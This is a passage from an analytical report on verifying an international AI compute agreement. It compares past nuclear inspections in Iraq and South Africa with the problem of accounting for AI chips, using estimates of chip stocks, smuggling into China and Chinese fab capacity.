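Iraq soon admitted to the enrichment program but withheld other information for four more years. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had supervised the weapons programs, left the country. Iraq then handed over many documents to pre-empt his revelations, as Jacques Baute, head of the IAEA's Iraq office, recounts in *Timeline Iraq* (2004). Iraq also gave details of a plan to extract highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel. According to a 1995 IAEA report, Iraq said it had been working toward April 1991 until bombing stopped the work in January. The material that inspectors had accounted for in November 1990 was therefore also at risk.

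### South Africa: rebuilding fifteen years of production

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, then decided in 1989 to stop. By September 1991 it had melted down the uranium from the bombs and returned it to the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect that month, and in October it declared the uranium without disclosing that it had come from bombs.

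The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete. Inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium the country had ever made, to see whether any was missing. VERTIC (2021), a British organization that studies verification, describes this as the only practical attempt to verify how much bomb material an enrichment program outside safeguards had produced.

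Their main check was a balance of uranium-235. An enrichment plant only splits the uranium it receives into a small enriched product and a large depleted remainder, so the uranium-235 in those two outputs, plus losses, should equal the amount that went in.

Suppose a plant received 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 700 kg of uranium-235. Its records show 300 kg in the enriched product and 400 kg in the depleted uranium, at a concentration of about 0.40%. If the true concentration was 0.35%, the depleted uranium would hold only about 350 kg. The other 50 kg could be in undeclared enriched uranium, and the IAEA treats 25 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. A small error in measuring this concentration can therefore make two bombs' worth of uranium-235 appear to be missing, or hide the fact that it is.

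In *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), IAEA inspectors reported "an apparent discrepancy" in the uranium balance for the pilot plant that had made the country's highly enriched uranium, and another for a larger plant that made reactor fuel. The pilot plant's managers had measured the enriched product carefully, but they had no formal program for checking measurements of the depleted uranium because it was worth so little. Records of electricity use, equipment availability and transfers matched the declared output. The team found "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

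Six months later, on 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed the bomb program. The inspectors' earlier statement about the uranium has not been contradicted, but they had missed, or at least not reported, what the uranium had been for. They had also visited a site in the Kalahari desert, taken samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had never carried out a test there, but it had dug two shafts for testing.

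Demetrius Perricos, who led the team and later co-wrote *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (1995), says in the PNNL interviews that inspectors would themselves have had to raise the question of bombs, because there was far too much highly enriched uranium for one research reactor. This is easier to say in hindsight, and the 1992 report doesn't mention it.

*The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993) reports that inspectors then made four more visits to investigate the discrepancies, reviewing the pilot plant's operating periods and shutdowns. Officials supplied technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant, which had reduced its output. The gap shrank until normal uncertainty in old records could explain it. The team also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and the result was consistent with the declaration. An audit of transfers between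 the Atomic Energy Corporation and the state arms company showed that all the uranium supplied for bombs had come back.

The method depended on some luck. South Africa had to keep its records for only five years but had kept about fifteen years' worth. Inspectors took samples of the paper and ink to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which independently confirmed the dates. But the president had ordered the destruction of documents about the weapons program on 17 March 1993, and officials finished destroying them the day before his announcement.

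Some doubt remained. Neither of the two IAEA reports gives the size of the discrepancies in kilograms, so outsiders can't tell how many bombs they might have accounted for. In September 1993, inspectors still hadn't resolved the discrepancy at the larger plant. The IAEA first drew its broader conclusion about South Africa for the year 2010, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014), by Olli Heinonen.

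An AI verifier could try a similar reconstruction at a chip factory. Suppose the records show that a factory made 1 million AI chips and that 30% failed testing. If only 25% really failed, 50,000 working chips would be missing from the books. Factories have commercial reasons to track the chips they sell, but perhaps less reason to keep exact records of scrap, just as South Africa neglected its depleted uranium. The South African government was also open with the inspection team, and only one plant there had made bomb material, but the team still needed almost two years.

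### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. The IAEA looked for nuclear weapons work, while a separate UN body, UNMOVIC, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Iraq handed over a 12,000-page declaration that December. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, said it contained almost no new evidence.

The IAEA made 247 inspections at 147 sites in Iraq. On 7 March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that it had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program, but that it needed more time to finish. By 1998 the agency had removed or destroyed Iraq's weapons-usable material and equipment and documented the old program in detail, so it only had to work out what had changed in the four years since. A chip verifier would be in the same position if it had a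 reliable opening inventory.

Inspectors could also settle particular accusations. Robert Kelley, a deputy leader of the IAEA team, describes several in *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*. The CIA believed Iraq wanted certain aluminum tubes for uranium centrifuges. Inspectors examined the purchase records, factories and stockpiles of Iraq's rocket program and found that the tubes were for rockets. The American government cited documents about uranium from Niger, which the IAEA's team leader needed only hours to identify as forgeries. President Bush showed satellite images of a former centrifuge factory as a sign of renewed work, but inspectors who could enter the building knew that it was now used to repair missile systems.

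The United States and its allies invaded anyway. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of weapons experts, then worked for 16 months with what the Acronym Institute calls unlimited access to occupied Iraq, and it could interrogate captured officials. Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004) reports that the group's leader, Charles Duelfer, told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear program after the 1991 war.

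Even the Survey Group did not certify that Iraq had nothing. Duelfer left open "the possibility (though small)" that some weapons remained, as quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. He said he did not expect "militarily significant" stocks to be hidden in Iraq, according to Salon (2004). An occupying power with far more access than any AI inspectorate could expect still gave only an upper limit on what Iraq might have, set low enough that the remainder would not matter.

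### How finding nothing came to look like hiding

IAEA Bulletin's *Seeking the Truth* (2004) recounts that Vice President Dick Cheney and others attacked Blix's credibility because he had led the IAEA when it missed the earlier program. In a review of Blix's book about the inspections, Patrick Clawson of the Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that Iraq had fooled both inspectors and spies before 1990, so it would have been imprudent to think outsiders knew everything it had done since 1998. He thought Blix could fairly have said there was no evidence of chemical weapons, but not that inspectors knew there were none.

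How much a failed search should change an official's mind depends heavily on this distrust. Suppose he put the chance of a secret Iraqi program at 80%. If inspectors had a 90% chance of finding it, a clean result should have lowered his estimate to about 29%. If he thought they had only a 10% chance, his estimate would have fallen only to 78%, even after 247 inspections. But the failure of the 1980s was a poor guide to the inspectors' chances in 2003, when they could search far more than two or three buildings at one declared site.

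Some critics went further and treated signs of innocence as evidence of guilt. Bush said the Iraqi scientists inspectors interviewed were intelligence officers with coached answers. Kelley says the IAEA knew from inspections in the 1990s that some of them were genuine scientists. If a scientist's confession would have been evidence of a hidden program, his denial had to be at least slight evidence against one. A government that treats both confessions and denials as evidence of guilt will reach the same conclusion whatever inspectors find.

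The later inquiries disagreed about the source of the error. Duelfer said that American analysts had lacked "ground truth" because the United States had few sources inside Iraq, according to PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004). David Kay, who led the Survey Group before him, gave a similar explanation. Kelley replies that the inspectors were in Iraq, many of them from American military and nuclear laboratories, and that Washington ignored their reports. He is defending his own team's work, but the Survey Group's findings support him on the tubes.

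### Chemical and biological weapons

Iraq's chemical weapons show how a government can be unable to prove that it has disarmed. The Survey Group judged that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, according to the key findings reproduced in TCA Reference Desk's *Iraq Survey Group Final Report* (2004). Because Iraq did this without witnesses, inspectors couldn't distinguish the weapons it had destroyed from any it might have hidden. In early 2003 UNMOVIC was still working through a list of "unresolved disarmament issues". Blix wrote in The Independent that Saddam also let others believe he still had weapons, to seem more dangerous than he was.

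The same could happen with AI chips. If a company scrapped 50,000 old chips without keeping proof, its government would be unable to account for them, and a rival could reasonably suspect a hidden data center. Governments would therefore need to start documenting scrapped chips well before they signed an agreement.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, went on to run a huge secret weapons program. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned far more about the program when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and Russia acknowledged it in 1992.

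South Africa also broke the convention. It developed biological weapons in the 1980s, and although it opened its nuclear sites to the IAEA, no international body verified that it had dismantled its biological weapons, as *Lessons Learned from the Dismantlement of South Africa's Biological, Chemical and Nuclear Weapons* points out. A state could likewise be completely open about its data centers under an AI agreement that did not cover its chip factories or military computers.

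### What separated the good findings from the bad

| | Iraq in the 1980s | South Africa, 1991–93 | Iraq, 2002–03 | An AI verifier at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Two or three buildings at Tuwaitha | Every place inspectors asked to see | Broad, often at short notice | Whatever states agree to, with military sites the likeliest gap |
| Records | Accounts of declared material | About 15 years of operating records | Detailed files from the 1990s | Sales records that often stop at resellers or smugglers |
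| Cooperation | Active deception | Open about uranium, and about bombs from 1993 | High, by Kelley's account | Uncertain, since the states would still be rivals |
| Insiders | None came forward in time | The government disclosed the program | Prominent defectors gave false leads | Whistleblower programs with no record yet |
| Audience | Trusted the finding | Later reports confirmed the uranium figures | Washington rejected the finding | Would probably divide along national lines |

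Access mattered in every case. Baute writes that during the years without inspections in Iraq, satellite images were "far from sufficient" for judging whether nuclear work was going on. But the two good nuclear findings also relied on good records. In South Africa the records showed how much uranium the plant could have made, and in Iraq inspectors used the old files to identify which people, equipment and buildings to check again. An AI inspectorate could get full access on its first day and still lack both kinds of records.

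Baute lists four conditions for an accurate finding: a technically strong team, independence from political pressure, support from other governments and an inspected state that does what inspectors ask. The state's cooperation would be the hardest to secure for AI. South Africa wanted the world to believe that it had given up its bombs, and Iraq in 2002 wanted to avoid a war. The United States and China might open their data centers to save an agreement, but each would also have commercial and military secrets to protect. If either refused a request, inspectors would struggle to tell whether it was protecting those secrets or hiding an undeclared cluster.

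Defectors can be very useful or very misleading. The engineer who fled Iraq in 1991 helped inspectors understand Tarmiya, and Kamel's departure led to documents that four years of inspections had not found. A decade later, a defector code-named Curveball claimed that Iraq had put biological weapons factories on trucks. German intelligence doubted him, but American analysts believed him without checking. Adnan al-Haideri, another defector, described facilities he thought Iraq would use for weapons, but inspectors visited them in 2002 and found them harmless. A whistleblower program for AI would therefore need inspectors who could visit the sites whistleblowers named, and governments that would accept the result when inspectors found nothing.

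### The successes nobody knows about

These cases are on record because something other than routine inspections revealed the truth. War exposed Iraq's first program, South Africa confessed, an army occupied Iraq in 2003, and a defector revealed much of the Soviet program. If a state hid a program that was never exposed, its inspections would be recorded as a success, because the inspectors found nothing and nobody proved them wrong.

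Suppose inspectors worked in ten countries that had secret programs. They found three, defectors and wars exposed three more, and four never came to light. Historians would know of six programs, of which inspectors had found half, and might put the detection probability at 50% when it was really 30%. Historians would also count the four mistaken clean findings as correct.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because it omits governments that inspections may have persuaded not to start secret programs. Baute believes that inspections in Iraq deterred any significant banned work during the 1990s, though he admits that deterrence is hard to measure. Deterrence strengthens the case for inspections as a whole, but it doesn't raise the chance of finding a state that cheats anyway.

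Too few cases are known to correct for the missing ones. This gap matters more for the United States and China than it did for Iraq, because no foreign team is likely to search either country as the Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq. If an AI verifier wrongly cleared either country, the mistake might never be discovered.

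## Whether the existing stock of AI chips can be accounted for

The sound findings about nuclear programs in South Africa and Iraq depended on good records. For AI chips, the closest thing to such records is Epoch AI's public count, compiled from financial reports, analysts' estimates and news coverage. Koopmanschap and Barten used this count to examine how many chips could be hidden. Of about 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese buyers as a group. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

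Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, but nobody has done that work.

The chips already traced were the easiest to trace. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which all publish accounts, own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Dozens of smaller cloud companies probably own most of the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI can't assign to an owner, and most smuggled chips seem to pass through similar companies or server assemblers.

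### Where the total comes from

Epoch AI has to infer the number of chips Nvidia shipped from its revenue. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales, it estimates how much revenue came from each chip model, then divides that by the model's estimated price. If a model brought in $30 billion at an estimated $30,000 per chip, the estimate would be one million chips. If the true average price was $28,500, Nvidia sold about 1,053,000.

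A 5% error across all 20.2 million chips would be about a million chips, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten think are unaccounted for.

Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a bug that had set Nvidia's prices too high and so made the chip count too low. Fixing it pushed the estimate for two chip models above the number Nvidia appeared to have disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its assumed prices slightly, and the total hardly changed. Google's self-designed chips are even harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that they amount to between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100 equivalents, a range of 1.4 million.

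The total is also out of date. Epoch AI's ownership data ran to the end of 2025, and its *AI chips* reports that about 800,000 more of Google's chips shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Owner, place and working order

A verifier needs to know who owns each chip, where it is, and whether it still works. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that its ownership data attributes chips "informally" and does not include the countries they are in. An American company's chips may be in Malaysia, and a Chinese company may be renting them.

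Even the seller may not know who ends up with a chip. Nvidia often sells to server assemblers, many in Taiwan, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners quotes Nvidia calling its figures for final customers "an estimation". Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia did not attribute smuggled chips to its largest customers. If that is wrong, some of the 15.7 million traced chips are not held by their supposed owners.

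To locate chips, Epoch AI keeps a separate catalogue of large data centers, using satellite images and building permits. Koopmanschap and Barten describe it as covering 15% of chips, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives the 15% as a share of computing power, about 2.5 million of 15 million H100e, at 13 American sites. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the catalogue covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites.

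Coverage of China is weaker. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters but treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the data were incomplete and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

Customs records are another way to trace which countries chips went to. In October 2026 Epoch AI used them to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. According to its ownership data, Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Adding its median estimate of smuggling, about 3% of the world's compute, would bring that to over 8%. The two results roughly agree, but this is only mildly reassuring because the methods cover different periods.

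Chips also wear out or become uneconomic. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years. Nvidia sold over a million AI chips in 2023. If they last three years, most would have stopped working by the end of 2026, but if they last six, most would still be running in 2028. Lifespan also depends on when owners choose to retire their chips. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave, a large cloud company, retired about half of its 2022 fleet during 2023 but would retire nothing in 2026 because customers still wanted older chips.

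| What a verifier wants to know | Best public figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | About 20.2 million | Depends on estimated prices |
| Who owns them | 78% of chips traced to a company | Weak on small cloud companies and Chinese buyers |
| Which country they are in | 72% of compute in the US, about 10% in China | Smugglers avoid or deceive customs |
| Which site they are at | 44% of compute | Covers mostly large sites |
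| Whether they work | A lifespan of three to six years | An assumption, with no count of scrapped chips |

### Estimating smuggling from both ends

In April 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of how many chips smugglers had taken into China. A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, once from diversion cases and once from the resale market.

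One tally of chip diversion uses allegations from indictments and news reports in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for all but about 30,000. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China, although the prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million worth arrived. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that appears to have far fewer chips in its data centers than it imported.

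Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate was about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated resale by multiplying the number of dealers in China by how many chips each sold. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. It also assumed that each dealer sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and more during the months in 2025 when the US restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Epoch AI then added chips that buyers import without a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

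It then averaged the two, giving more weight to the diversion cases, and arrived at 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The biggest source of uncertainty in estimates of diversion is the detection rate, the share of smuggling that journalists or prosecutors discover. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, although a note to the same report gives 10% to 60%. It based the rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). If 150,000 H100e in the known cases reached China, the total smuggled would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. The known cases cannot settle which rate is right, because the rate also depends on how much smuggling went undetected.

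The combined interval is probably too narrow. Averaging two estimates narrows the range if their errors are unrelated, but both estimates depend on investigative journalists, and five cases appear on both lists. If the two estimates were too high or too low together, the combined interval would run from about 200,000 to about 2 million.

### What earlier estimates got right

According to Epoch AI, a late 2023 analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested that AI chip smuggling was still fairly limited but would grow. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

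CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some sellers told reporters that they labeled shipments as tea or toys.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure. But Epoch AI based its resale model partly on the CNAS model, including its assumptions about the number of dealers and how much each sold, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. The estimates differ more in computing power, because Epoch AI thinks newer chips made up a larger share of those smuggled. It estimates 159,000 H100 equivalents for 2024, while CNAS estimates 103,000.

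### How far a reconstructed ledger could be out

A ledger here means a record of every chip made and where it went. The smuggling estimate gives some idea of how wrong a ledger can be when researchers have to reconstruct it years later. The upper end of the estimate's interval is more than five times the lower end, and the true figure could exceed the median by about 940,000 H100e, roughly 4% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

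The error is much larger as a share of China's chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100 equivalents through legal imports and domestic production.

| Chips smuggled into China (H100e) | China's total | Share missing from legal sales and production records |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | about 1.5 million | 19% |
| 660,000 | about 1.9 million | 35% |
| 1.6 million | about 2.8 million | 57% |

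An American verifier could therefore have a good record of the world's chips and a very poor one of China's.

The same problem exists for individual companies. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, discusses how many chips the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has. DeepSeek reported training one of its models on H800s, which Nvidia had sold legally in China. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, said that DeepSeek and its parent company also had at least 10,000 H100s, which could never legally be sold there. CSIS points out that DeepSeek would have reason to conceal any H100s, since admitting to them would mean admitting to breaking American law.

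### The chips that TSMC made for Huawei

A chip can also disappear from the records before it is finished. Factories print chips on silicon wafers and cut each wafer into pieces called dies. The same company or another one then packages the dies with memory to make a working AI chip.

Dies made by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC reached Huawei through an intermediary, despite American export controls. According to the sources CNAS cites, TSMC told the American government about a possible violation in October 2024, and by April 2025 it faced a potential fine of $1 billion or more. By then Huawei already had the dies. CNAS counts both TSMC and China's SMIC as manufacturers of Huawei's AI chips.

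TSMC presumably had accurate records of how many dies it made and which customer ordered them. An auditor who checked only those records would have missed the diversion, because the customer's name was misleading. To catch it, the auditor would have had to follow the dies to the finished chips and then to a data center.

Counts of finished chips also leave out dies in storage. Epoch AI estimates how many finished chips Huawei shipped, and assumes that Huawei sold everything it produced. If Huawei had stored dies while waiting for memory, the estimate would not include them, but Huawei could later turn them into AI chips without making more dies. A verifier's opening inventory would therefore have to include dies and memory as well as chips.

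### Plan A's 98.5%

The AI Futures Project's Plan A estimates that verifiers could locate 98.5% of existing chips after a deal. Using today's public data, Epoch AI can identify the owners of 78% of chips and the locations of 44% of compute. These lower figures are not a fair test of Plan A's estimate, which assumes that companies have opened their records and inspectors have had time to use them.

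Still, accounting for 98.5% of 20.2 million chips would allow verifiers to miss only about 300,000. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's compute, so verifiers would have to find at least half of them even if they found every other chip.

Growth in the stock of AI chips could make accounting for it easier. In Plan A's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e by the start of 2029. Even if smugglers had taken 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025 and all of them still worked, they would be only 0.8% of that total. Gaps in old records matter less as the stock grows, provided new sales don't leave gaps of the same size.

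Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from about 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, while Nvidia's total shipments also nearly tripled. Smuggling may now be falling, since prosecutors have broken up several large operations and Washington has loosened its export controls on paper, but Epoch AI does not predict whether it will rise or fall.

With 200 million H100e in the world, the missing 1.5% would be 3 million, more than any estimate above of China's entire stock at the end of 2025.

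### What inspectors could add

Comparing sales records with site visits can reveal that chips are missing, as it did with Megaspeed. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. Nobody could have learned from Nvidia's revenue that about 50,000 chips, or 37%, were missing from one company. The comparison did not show where the chips had gone, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

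Chips at well-documented companies would be much easier to account for. CoreWeave has told investors how many chips it had and how much power its data centers could supply. Epoch AI estimates from these disclosures that CoreWeave was running the equivalent of about 781,000 H100s at the end of 2025. A check based on power per chip at another site gives 734,000, about 6% lower. Inspectors could resolve nearly all of that difference by reading serial numbers in CoreWeave's data halls.

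Serial numbers would be especially valuable for checking China's declaration, because the government could use public estimates to choose a plausible total. Suppose it declared 1.9 million H100e, including 660,000 that had been smuggled in, and inspectors found all of them. The declaration would almost exactly match Epoch AI's median estimate. But if 1.6 million H100e had actually been smuggled in, another 940,000 would still be hidden.

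China would find it harder to choose plausible serial numbers if Nvidia and the server makers gave verifiers the serial number of every chip they had sold. Verifiers could then ask each buyer to produce the particular chips it had bought. If a Malaysian company couldn't produce some of its chips, those chips should appear in China's declaration. Verifiers would list any that didn't as missing, and would no longer need to guess the detection rate.

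Accounting for restricted chips would work best if China cooperated. Selling them does not break Chinese law, so Beijing could order dealers and buyers to declare them without first offering amnesty. But some foreign middlemen would be admitting to crimes, so Plan A includes legal amnesty.

Someone also has to keep the records up to date. CNAS recommends that exporters notify the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, whenever a restricted chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. The bureau would need more money to use that information. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the bureau's annual budget for export enforcement was about $55 million.

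### The errors that would remain

Chips scrapped without proof would be the hardest to account for. If verifiers reject every undocumented claim of scrapping, they will accuse honest companies and count destroyed chips as hidden. If they accept every claim, a cheater can say that any missing chips were scrapped.

Ownership records become less reliable with each resale. Suppose each seller has a 95% chance of recording the next owner correctly. After four sales, the chance that the full record is correct is about 81%. Site visits can correct the record if inspectors find the chip, but not if the last known owner was a shell company that has closed.

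Double counting is more dangerous, because it makes missing chips appear to be present. It can happen because many companies use chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, most of them rented. If both OpenAI and its cloud providers declared those chips and the verifier added the declarations together, the ledger would include about 1.7 million H100e that don't exist. That is enough to conceal all the smuggled chips even at the top of Epoch AI's interval. Matching serial numbers would catch the duplicates unless someone had copied the numbers onto other hardware. Inspectors would then have to test whether the chips in the racks worked.

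Suppose that after a year of this work, 500,000 H100e were still missing. Owners could document that they had scrapped 200,000, and claimed without proof to have scrapped another 200,000. Nobody could explain the last 100,000. An honest verifier would have to set the ceiling on hidden compute at 300,000 H100e, plus a margin for any chips left out of the manufacturers' records, even if it privately believed most of the unproven scrapping claims.

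## Whether a state could make AI chips in secret

A secret chip factory, or fab, would make the verifier's upper bound on hidden compute unreliable, because its chips would never appear in sales or customs records. To certify a country that makes its own AI chips, a verifier therefore has to know every fab that could make them and count what each one produces.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes three ways a state could cheat. The state could under-report the output of a declared fab, run undeclared machines inside a declared fab, or build an undeclared fab.

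### What it takes to make an AI chip

A fab builds chips layer by layer on a silicon wafer 300 mm across. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it with light, and other machines etch the pattern into the film. A wafer of advanced chips goes through hundreds of steps over two or three months. The fab does this work in a clean room because a speck of dust can ruin a chip.

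Engineers label each generation of the chipmaking process in nanometers (nm), and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. The most advanced fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Older deep ultraviolet machines can reach 7 nm, but the fab has to print the finest layers several times, which adds steps and defects.

Each processor die uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Advanced packaging means placing this memory beside the processor and connecting the two.

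| What a secret producer needs | Who might notice | How hard it is to replace or hide |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, the only supplier | Very hard to replace, though China is trying |
| Deep ultraviolet machines | ASML, Nikon and Canon | Easier, because used machines and parts are on sale |
| Etching, deposition and inspection tools | Mainly American and Japanese toolmakers | Hard to replace, but owners can move them between fabs |
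| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Hard to make, but small and easy to stockpile |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, which dominates it | Possible in China, with many failures |

A shortage of other tools can limit chip production even when a company has enough lithography machines. CSIS reported that in December 2024 SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had enough lithography machines for 85,000 advanced wafers a month at its two main Shanghai sites. It was making only about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm because it was short of American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement. A verifier that counted only lithography machines would have put SMIC's maximum output far too high.

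### How many chips a small fab could produce

A fab's yearly output of AI compute is the number of wafers it starts each month, times 12, times the dies per wafer, times the yield (the share of dies that work), times the H100e per working die.

The best public figures for a Chinese process cover SMIC's 7 nm line, which makes dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. They come from CSIS, which relied on unnamed industry sources in early 2025. Each wafer holds about 80 dies, of which about 16 (20%) work fully. Huawei puts two dies in each Ascend 910C, so the 16 good dies make eight chips, of which about six survive packaging. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100 at inference (running a trained model). One wafer therefore provides about 3.6 H100 equivalents (H100e), or about 0.225 H100e per good die.

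A small fab that started 1,000 wafers a month would make 960,000 dies a year, of which 192,000 would work. At 0.225 H100e each, that comes to about 43,000 H100e.

| Wafers started per month | H100e a year at 10% yield | At 20% yield | At 40% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4,300 | 8,600 | 17,000 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 43,000 | 86,000 |
| 5,000 | 108,000 | 216,000 | 432,000 |
| 20,000 | 432,000 | 864,000 | 1.7 million |

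A secret fab's yield would probably be toward the left of the table, because engineers improve yield by making a lot of wafers and studying what went wrong, and a small line gives them less to learn from. The 60% figure also overstates the chips' usefulness for some purposes, since CSIS reports that DeepSeek considered Ascend chips unattractive for training. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites the same DeepSeek finding for the 60% figure, so it isn't independent confirmation.

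Memory supply can limit production more than die yield does. Suppose the 1,000-wafer fab makes enough good dies for 96,000 chips a year, but the state can secretly obtain HBM for only 20,000. About 15,000 chips would work after packaging, providing 9,000 H100e, and doubling the die yield would not raise that total.

A small fab is also a slow way to accumulate compute. At 20% yield, the 1,000-wafer fab would need about 15 years to match the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took into China through 2025. Stockpiling parts can also be faster than running a small fab. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei got more than 2 million dies from TSMC through shell companies. At the same packaging losses, those dies would make about 450,000 H100e, or ten years of the small fab's output. CSIS's sources said that before American controls took effect in December 2024, Huawei had also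 bought enough HBM, mostly from Samsung, for at least a year of planned production.

### Where China's production stood in late 2026

SMIC was the only Chinese company mass-producing 7 nm-class logic chips in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). It was using 93.7% of its total capacity and could not meet demand. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that revenue reached another record in the third quarter, at $3.19 billion.

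Counting China's advanced fabs is therefore still a small job, but it may grow. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) relays a February Nikkei report that SMIC, Hua Hong and several chipmakers linked to Huawei were expanding advanced production or planning to start it. China aimed to raise output from under 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, to 100,000 within one to two years, and to add another 500,000 by 2030. At 20% yield and 3.6 H100e a wafer, 100,000 wafers a month would provide about 4.3 million H100e a year if every wafer went to AI chips. The actual total would be lower because Huawei also needs 7 nm wafers for phones, laptops and telecom equipment.

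Outsiders don't agree on the present total either. CSIS's sources said in early 2025 that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of that year. The Japanese report, two months after that date, put China's entire advanced output below 20,000 wafers a month. SMIC may have missed its target, or the two figures may measure different things. If a verifier used the lower figure and the higher one was right, the verifier would miss up to 1.3 million H100e a year.

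Huawei says its chips are ahead of schedule. According to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), customers had installed more than 1,000 "super-nodes", large groups of tightly connected Ascend 910C chips, and a newer model, the Ascend 950, was in large-scale commercial use. The Ascend 960 is due in early 2027. An inspectorate would have to update its estimate of H100-equivalents (H100e) per die with each model, because the same number of wafers would yield more compute.

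There is less public information about memory. CSIS names two Chinese companies, CXMT and XMC, as HBM producers. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Global Times), reports that CXMT's third-quarter revenue was about seven times its level a year earlier and that yields were rising at its three fabs, but does not say how much of the output was HBM. This is a serious gap for a verifier, because an HBM shortage would be the best reason to think that a secret Chinese fab could not make many usable chips.

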